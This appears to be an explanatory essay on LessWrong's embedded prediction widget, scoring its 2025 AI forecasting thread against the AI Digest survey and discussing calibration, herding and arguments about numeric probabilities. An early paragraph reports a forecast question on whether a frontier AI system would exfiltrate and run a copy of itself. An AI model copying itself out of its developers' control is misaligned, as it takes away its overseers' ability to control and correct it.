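SB 1047 was a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A "no" on the SB 1047 question is hard to confirm because it requires proving a negative, and the evidence is indirect. In *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of forecasts, Jessica Taylor assessed a prediction that AI would become capable that year of causing a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, and judged it likely false. Her verdict is about AI's capability rather than actual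 damage, and $100 million is a much lower bar, so "no" is probable but unconfirmed.

Loose wording may also have affected the votes on another of Habryka's questions, which asked whether "we" would observe a frontier AI system successfully exfiltrate, copy and run a copy of itself. Of 43 voters, 18 gave this less than 10% and seven gave it 50% or more. One reader thought it very unlikely because AI companies were presumably guarding against self-replication in particular. The split may reflect real disagreement about AI. But the question did not distinguish between a staged test and an escape onto the open internet, so some voters may have been thinking of one and some of the other.

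### How much six questions can show

An average of 0.196 could come from good or mediocre forecasting. Even if the group's mean forecasts had exactly matched the true chance of each event, the expected score on these six questions would be about 0.22, because four of the six means were within 13 points of 50%. If the outcomes were independent, luck alone would typically move the average by about 0.06 in either direction.

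The outcomes were not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A model that reached 75% on FrontierMath would also have passed 50%, and fast progress in AI would have made several of the other events more likely. Voters also chose whether to take part, and different people answered different questions.

Scoring the mean forecast, as the table does, also makes voters look more accurate than they were on average. The average of the individual Brier scores always equals the score of the mean plus the variance of the forecasts. On the 50% FrontierMath question, the mean scored 0.394 and the variance was 0.026, so the average individual score was 0.42.

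The dates of the votes could matter most, because the thread announced no closing date and someone who voted in June could have known things that a January voter did not. Forecasting contests avoid this with a deadline. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, for instance, ranks people by their forecasts as of 17 January and ignores later changes. LessWrong records when each prediction was made, and jimrandomh posted a sample database query that returns the times, so anyone could rescore the thread using only early votes.

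There is weak evidence that few people used hindsight when they voted. After January, anyone who had read about o3-mini could have put 99% on the Model Autonomy question, but nobody had gone above 90% by late summer. The evidence is even weaker for the FrontierMath question, because the news came gradually and a late vote would not stand out.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI, ran a better-organised survey at the same time. Its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked about benchmarks, OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue and public opinion. It kept individual answers private by default, whereas LessWrong showed who had given each answer. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reported 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Like LessWrong's participants, they were self-selected, and they came mostly through AI Digest's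 newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly the final 40.7% and much closer than LessWrong's. The survey was open when OpenAI announced o3, and errors from before and after the announcement largely cancelled out. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low before it and about 10 points too high after it.

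LessWrong's voters all had the chance to see the o3 result, so they should be compared with the later group. The thread's means for the 50% and 75% marks imply a median forecast of roughly 70%, about 30 points too high. Asking about 75% may have made that score seem like a reasonable expectation. But Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) asked for a number without suggesting one, and its median in February 2025 was still about 66%. Only 15 people had answered, but their median suggests that the question format doesn't fully explain the overestimate.

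The survey did no better than the thread on OpenAI's risk ratings. It was closer on whether Model Autonomy would rise to Medium, with a median forecast of 65% against 54% on LessWrong. Its forecasts were 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating and 30% for a rise in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and both ratings rose. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26. AI Digest voided its question about persuasion because OpenAI had removed the category.

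The survey's numerical questions also showed how far off the forecasts were, which yes-or-no questions cannot. On LessWrong, a vote against any model reaching 50% on FrontierMath would have earned the same score whether the best model finished at 10% or at 49%. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They were better on benchmarks, although they underestimated performance on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, by 20 points. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 77% of those ranges contained it across the seven numerical questions, but only 58% did on revenue.

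### Use after the thread

The feature had just launched, but the thread still drew a respectable number of votes, and readers added their own questions. One was whether an AI would achieve a superhuman rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, by the end of 2025. Six people answered, with probabilities from 35% to 97%. Another was whether the LessWrong user Thane Ruthenis would believe at the end of the year that AI had stalled at roughly the level of GPT-4.

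There is little sign that the habit spread. Eight months later, the thread listed only one other post that linked to it, about how people phrase the predictions they ask others to make. There does not seem to be a 2026 Prediction Thread, or the leaderboard that jimrandomh had mentioned. AI Digest did repeat its survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the researchers who helped to run the survey had found it useful to record their forecasts and check them a year later.

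## Does asking for numbers improve judgment?

Embedded predictions made it easier for writers to follow the norm of stating in numbers how likely they think their claims are. People on LessWrong had argued about that norm before the feature existed.

The basic case for numbers is that a word such as "likely" can hide a disagreement. If a writer uses it to mean 85% and a reader takes it to mean 60%, both will think they agree. The Brier score gives a way to measure the damage. The expected score for entering q when the right probability is p can be rewritten as

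p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The second term is the penalty for entering the wrong number. For the reader who heard 60% instead of 85%, it is 0.25² = 0.0625, a quarter of the gap between a perfect score and the score from always saying 50%. The penalty for rounding 63% to 60% is only 0.0009. This is a good reason to give rough numbers, but little reason to make them precise.

Numbers also give critics something specific to dispute. In *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, Ngo thought people changed their minds in 2020 partly because surprising probabilities were easy to notice. But most of those probabilities, including Pace's 30%, came with a stated assumption that critics could dispute, which a click on the widget doesn't provide.

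The other main benefit is that numerical predictions can be scored. A writer who says only that something "could well happen" can claim credit if it does and avoid blame if it doesn't.

### Doubts from before the feature existed

A member of the LessWrong team wanted to add bars like Arbital's but had doubts about them. One doubt was that philosophy and mathematics advance mostly through proof, or when people become very confident of a few simple claims after ruling out every alternative, and rarely through attaching probabilities to things.

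If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 60% chance of being right. With 100 steps at 99% each, the chance falls to 37%. The widget stops at 99%, so it can't express the certainty that long arguments need at each step.

Another user replied that the bars were useful for more than forecasting, since on Arbital they had shown who endorsed or rejected the claims in a post, and how strongly. This answer is fair but limited. If several careful readers give one step of a proof a 40% chance of being correct, the author knows where to look for a mistake, but the votes won't help to fix it.

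The team member also worried that forecasting sites seemed bad at finding better ways to divide up a problem, which is where much intellectual progress comes from. People put effort into whichever concepts were easiest to turn into questions, and then had a stake in keeping them. The growth questions in *AGI Predictions* are a good example, because they were easy to measure but did not cover every case.

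LessWrong later reduced this pressure by not scoring predictions, which lets authors ask about fuzzy concepts. But nobody can check calibration on questions that never resolve, so the forum has mostly given up a track record to allow loose questions.

A third worry was that writers might hold back a post for fear that readers would think them a "Bad Rationalist" for leaving out the numbers. The user who raised this suggested keeping polls on separate pages. Arbital had pages with a single poll, pages that listed many polls, and essays with polls in them. LessWrong could have allowed only the first two, but it let authors put a prediction in any post or comment.

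The fear that a norm of including predictions would discourage people from posting seems to have been exaggerated. Most authors soon stopped using the widget, and leaving it out was normal. A strong norm would have produced many more predictions. This evidence can't rule out some harm, though, because it doesn't include posts that people were too nervous to publish.

### Slow updating

Publishing numbers may also discourage people from changing their minds. In *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, Christiano (2018) describes a forecaster, Bob, who says in January that a recession that summer is 75% likely. By February he believes 50%. Saying so would make him look indecisive and get him little credit if the recession comes. If he stays at 75%, he still has an even chance of looking clever. He compromises on 70%, and anyone who understands his incentives can predict that his number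 will keep falling.

Christiano thought this was usually unconscious. He was also wary of criticising people who update slowly as a remedy, because they might respond by not updating at all. Critics could also mistake honest forecasters for slow updaters. Suppose that an event, if it is coming, has a 1% chance of giving a visible sign on any day. Each day without a sign multiplies the odds that it is coming by 0.99, so the odds take about 69 days to halve. An honest forecaster would lower their number slightly every day for months and look just like Bob.

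A LessWrong commenter active in forecasting tournaments replied that the solution was to expect explanations. If readers give credit for reasoning, Bob can point to the evidence that moved him, and a large jump is easier to justify than a small one. Another commenter suggested scoring Bob every day as if he had repeated his latest forecast. Under the Brier score, his expected score would then be 0.04 worse on each day he said 70% while believing 50%, so he would do best to switch at once.

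LessWrong users predict with a click, which is neither explained nor scored. But the bar shows only a person's current number, which removes some of Bob's embarrassment. In the early discussion, one user wanted prominent members to assign wildly different probabilities to the same claim from week to week, so that everyone would see how rough the numbers were. The same user wanted old numbers to disappear by default, but worried that showing undated numbers would make it look as though hardly anyone ever updated.

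### Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year

The best-known objection to putting numbers on AI timelines comes from LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose report had used comparisons with biology to forecast when AGI would arrive. The forecast centred on about 2050.

Yudkowsky called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had avoided translating his intuitions into probabilities because he feared they would be "stupider than my intuitions" if he relied on them. He also worried about the effect of timelines on people's mental health. He accepted that his behaviour implied some probability distribution, and that its median seemed to be well before 2050. But he argued that predicting when a new technology will arrive is so hard that nobody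 should expect these probabilities to be much good.

His complaint about the report is partly about anchoring. He thought its model was worthless for timing AGI and that people should throw it out so it could not influence them. He thought that listing the model's uncertainties and adding alternative calculations would probably make things worse, because readers would give a long and careful report more authority.

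A researcher can be right to abandon a project because it feels hopeless, without ever having a number in mind. If someone then demands a percentage, the researcher may give one that reflects the last figure they heard. One reader called the fear about stupid probabilities inane, but the reader's argument goes too far. It holds that intuitions predict nothing until someone turns them into probabilities, so the numbers can only reveal how bad the intuitions were.

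The stronger reply is that other people cannot check an unstated forecast. When Metaculus users later moved their forecast for AGI from 2052 to 2035, people argued about whether this vindicated Yudkowsky. A defender admitted that "well before 2050" justified only a small change of opinion, because Yudkowsky had never given a full distribution. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept implying he was better at prediction than others while making almost no concrete predictions. He thought anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should name a better one and be willing to compare the two.

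The defender's best point was that most of what people know comes from explaining things that have already happened. People can compare how well two theories fit the known facts without recording a forecast. Giving extra weight to written predictions is a sensible guard against hindsight and lying, but it is a mistake to allow no other basis for conclusions.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also contains a good argument for numbers, although Yudkowsky did not offer it as one. A character insists that anyone unsure about AGI should spread their forecast over a longer period. Yudkowsky asks about a very spread-out forecast with a median 50,000 years away. By the character's reasoning, this forecast should be very humble, but it implies roughly a 99% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years. The character has to admit that this is overconfident, which was not obvious until Yudkowsky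 put a percentage on it.

### Seeing other people's votes

The 2020 complaint about anchoring came up again on the day the feature returned. Under habryka's thread, Ben Pace wrote that he would prefer to click to reveal the votes, so that he could answer before being anchored. A setting from 2020, "Hide other users' Elicit predictions until I have predicted myself", still did this, but a member of the LessWrong team had not known to look for it, so few ordinary readers probably used it.

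The setting also leaked information about other people's votes. When Pace hovered over a part of the bar where others had voted, the question's text vanished and nothing replaced it, so he could tell that somebody had voted there but not who.

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) describes a field experiment on Estimize, a site where analysts, students and other volunteers forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Users could normally see the current average and everyone else's forecasts. In 2015 the researchers chose stocks and users at random, hid this information and asked for a blind forecast. They compared each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the full page.

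People who saw the other forecasts were individually more accurate, but the group average was more accurate when people forecast blind. The researchers then showed the blind forecasters the hidden information and let them revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts beat the average of the revised ones ten times, lost twice and tied once. The results convinced Estimize to hide the average from all its users that November. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that the site's average beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see each other's estimates, and 64% when they could not.

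The two results are compatible because averaging cancels only the errors that people don't share. If n people's errors each have variance s², and any two of them have correlation r, the error of the average has variance

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding people shrinks only the second term. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 people, about the number who forecast a typical company on Estimize, make forecasts without seeing each other's numbers, and that their errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.1. The error variance of their average is then 0.16. If seeing each other's numbers cuts each person's error variance to 0.8 but raises the correlation to 0.4, the error variance of the average rises to 0.35, so the group's forecast gets worse even though each person's improves.

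LessWrong's display of usernames could add to the problem. Da and Huang found that Estimize users put less weight on their own knowledge after seeing forecasts from influential users, who were no more accurate than anyone else. A LessWrong reader who sees that a famous alignment researcher has answered 80% may well do the same.

Earnings forecasts differ from LessWrong's questions because Estimize's users were estimating a figure that would be public within weeks, and accurate users won points and prizes. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a debate in which some expect other people's answers to help by grounding a person's guess, while others expect herding. Someone who knows little about a LessWrong question may benefit from seeing the votes. But blind votes are better for anyone who wants to use the group's average,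 and first votes are better than revised ones because people who answer blind can still move towards the others' answers afterwards.

### What the evidence on calibration shows

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the widget improved anyone's calibration. Such a study would be hard to do, since few people have answered enough questions and LessWrong doesn't record the outcomes.

The closest large dataset comes from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists have recorded predictions since 2008. Anyone could write or judge a question, and there were no rankings or prizes. One analysis covered 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users on 14,033 questions. Most users (1,160) made fewer than five predictions, while the 76 most active made 68% of the total.

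| Predictions made | Users | Mean Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 47.8% |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 38.8% |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 31.2% |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 22.2% |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 11.2% |
| More than 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 5.6% |

The last column shows how far towards 50% each group should have moved its forecasts to get the best score. For people who made a single prediction, a forecast of 90% should have been about 71%. Among users with fewer than five predictions, events given 80–90% happened only 50–60% of the time. About 41% of the questions that occasional users answered came out yes, and someone who entered 41% every time would have scored 0.242, slightly better than people who predicted once.

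The table compares different people, so it doesn't establish that practice works. Those who were good at predicting, or cared about it, may have been the ones who stayed. A better test is whether the same people improved. Among users with more than 100 predictions, their last 50 predictions were no better than their first 50 in either Brier score or overconfidence. These users may have moved on to harder questions, which would hide some improvement. One experienced forecaster also objected that 100 predictions was too few, because people learn from outcomes. They thought their own forecasts had become decent only after about 100 questions had resolved.

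People who revised their predictions did not get better scores either. This is weak evidence about whether revising helps, because three users made 51% of the 9,230 revisions.

LessWrong's voters are probably closer to PredictionBook's occasional users than to its enthusiasts in how often they predict. They also get less feedback, because they usually have to remember the question and look up the answer, whereas PredictionBook's users could see their questions judged. A few votes without feedback are unlikely to improve judgment if hundreds of predictions with it produced no clear improvement.

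There is better evidence for training. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a course in probability over four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The course took less than an hour, and people who took it had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who did not. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 by about 0.01 to 0.02.

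Even this result is in dispute. A study of the tournaments' first two years, led by Mellers, had concluded that both training and teamwork improved forecasting. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that tries to separate a person's ability from the circumstances of each forecast, and reached different conclusions. Participants could choose their questions and answer at any time before the deadline, so some may have looked skilled because they picked easy questions and answered them late, as Mellers summarises the criticism in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*. Mellers planned to examine the question jointly with critics.

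The same criticism applies to LessWrong's 2025 thread. If the course helped, the benefit came from its teaching, which covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Readers enter a number in the widget, but it offers no advice on how to arrive at one.

Play-money betting data are a poor measure of LessWrong readers' skill. In Manifold's totals, people who had joined through well-known rationalist writers were losing on average. One of them, who was down 192 units of the site's currency, found that all their resolved bets had made money or broken even, and that the losses were on paper, in questions still open. Almost every other large source of new users also had a negative total.

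### The 14% that nobody chose

A probability can look like a judgement without being one. LessWrong's annual review, for example, selects about 50 of the best posts from the year before last. When a post reaches 100 karma, the site's measure of net votes, a bot opens a market on Manifold on whether it will be selected and sets the opening probability at 14%.

The 14% figure is a reasonable base rate. LessWrong had 4,244 posts from 2024, of which 364 had at least 100 karma, and 50 out of 364 is 13.7%. But the figure is the same for every post. A trader who went through the markets found many with no trades, including some where 14% was clearly too high. For example, readers had upvoted an announcement of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death, but were very unlikely to choose a link to an obituary as one of the year's best posts. On some posts, the trader was willing to bet at 99% that the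 answer was no.

Few people corrected the numbers because the reward was tiny. Even when Manifold's currency could still be exchanged for dollars, someone who was completely right about a new post could earn only about ten cents.

These untouched markets would do well on the usual tests. If 50 of the 364 posts are selected, a forecaster who says 14% every time is almost perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.12. That is better than the 0.196 for the six questions in the 2025 thread, where people had thought about the answers. The score is low only because most posts are not selected, and giving every post the same forecast doesn't help anyone predict which ones will be.

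LessWrong's own widget avoids the worst of this. It has no opening value, so a question nobody has answered shows an empty bar, and it shows who cast each vote. A Manifold market also lists its traders, but someone who sees only the 14% can't tell whether it is a bot's starting point or a price that fifty people have traded on.
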